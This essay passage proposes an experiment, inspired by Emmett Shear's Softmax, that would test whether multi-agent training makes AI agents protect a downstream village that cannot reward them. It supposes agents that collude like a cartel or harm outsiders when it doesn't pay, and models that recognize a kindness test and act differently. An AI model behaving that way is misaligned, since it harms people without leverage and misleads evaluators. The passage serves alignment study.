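TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025) reports that Shear divides alignment into two problems: whether a system has the capacity to align and whether it does so. Predicting what others want, dividing work and keeping agreements are abilities that help an agent protect people, but also help it form a cartel. An agent disposed to cooperate with everyone affected would also use these abilities for people who cannot reward or punish it.

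An experiment could separate the two by adding people outside the team. Suppose two agents run farms beside a river, and a village downstream loses 5 points per round because of their waste. The agents can stop the waste only by closing two valves at the same moment, and each loses 1 point for doing so. Protecting the village requires them to cooperate, but they earn more if they leave the valves open. The researchers would train the agents without a village, then run three versions of the test.

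| Version | Agents that care about the village | Agents that help only when it pays | Agents that cannot coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents earn a reward for protecting the village | Close the valves | Close the valves | Fail |
| No such reward, but the village can stop supplying seed | Close the valves | Close the valves | Fail |
| No such reward, and the village can do nothing | Close the valves | Let the waste flow | Fail |

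The first version measures ability, and only the third shows disposition. The second matters because it resembles Softmax's training worlds, where everyone depends on everyone else. In that version, agents that care about the village behave exactly like agents that need its seed.

To learn what multi-agent training contributes, researchers would start from one model and train some copies among other agents and some alone, with the same amount of farming practice. If the first group closed the valves more often in the third version, that would be some evidence for organic alignment. If it improved only in the first two, the training would have produced better teammates without making them kinder to outsiders. Language models complicate the comparison because they have already learned from human writing to look after villages in stories, and they may recognize a test of kindness. The researchers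 would need to measure each model before training too, hide the village among other details, and increase what the agents lose by closing the valves to see how much they would give up. Eventually, people should take the villagers' place, with real money at stake.
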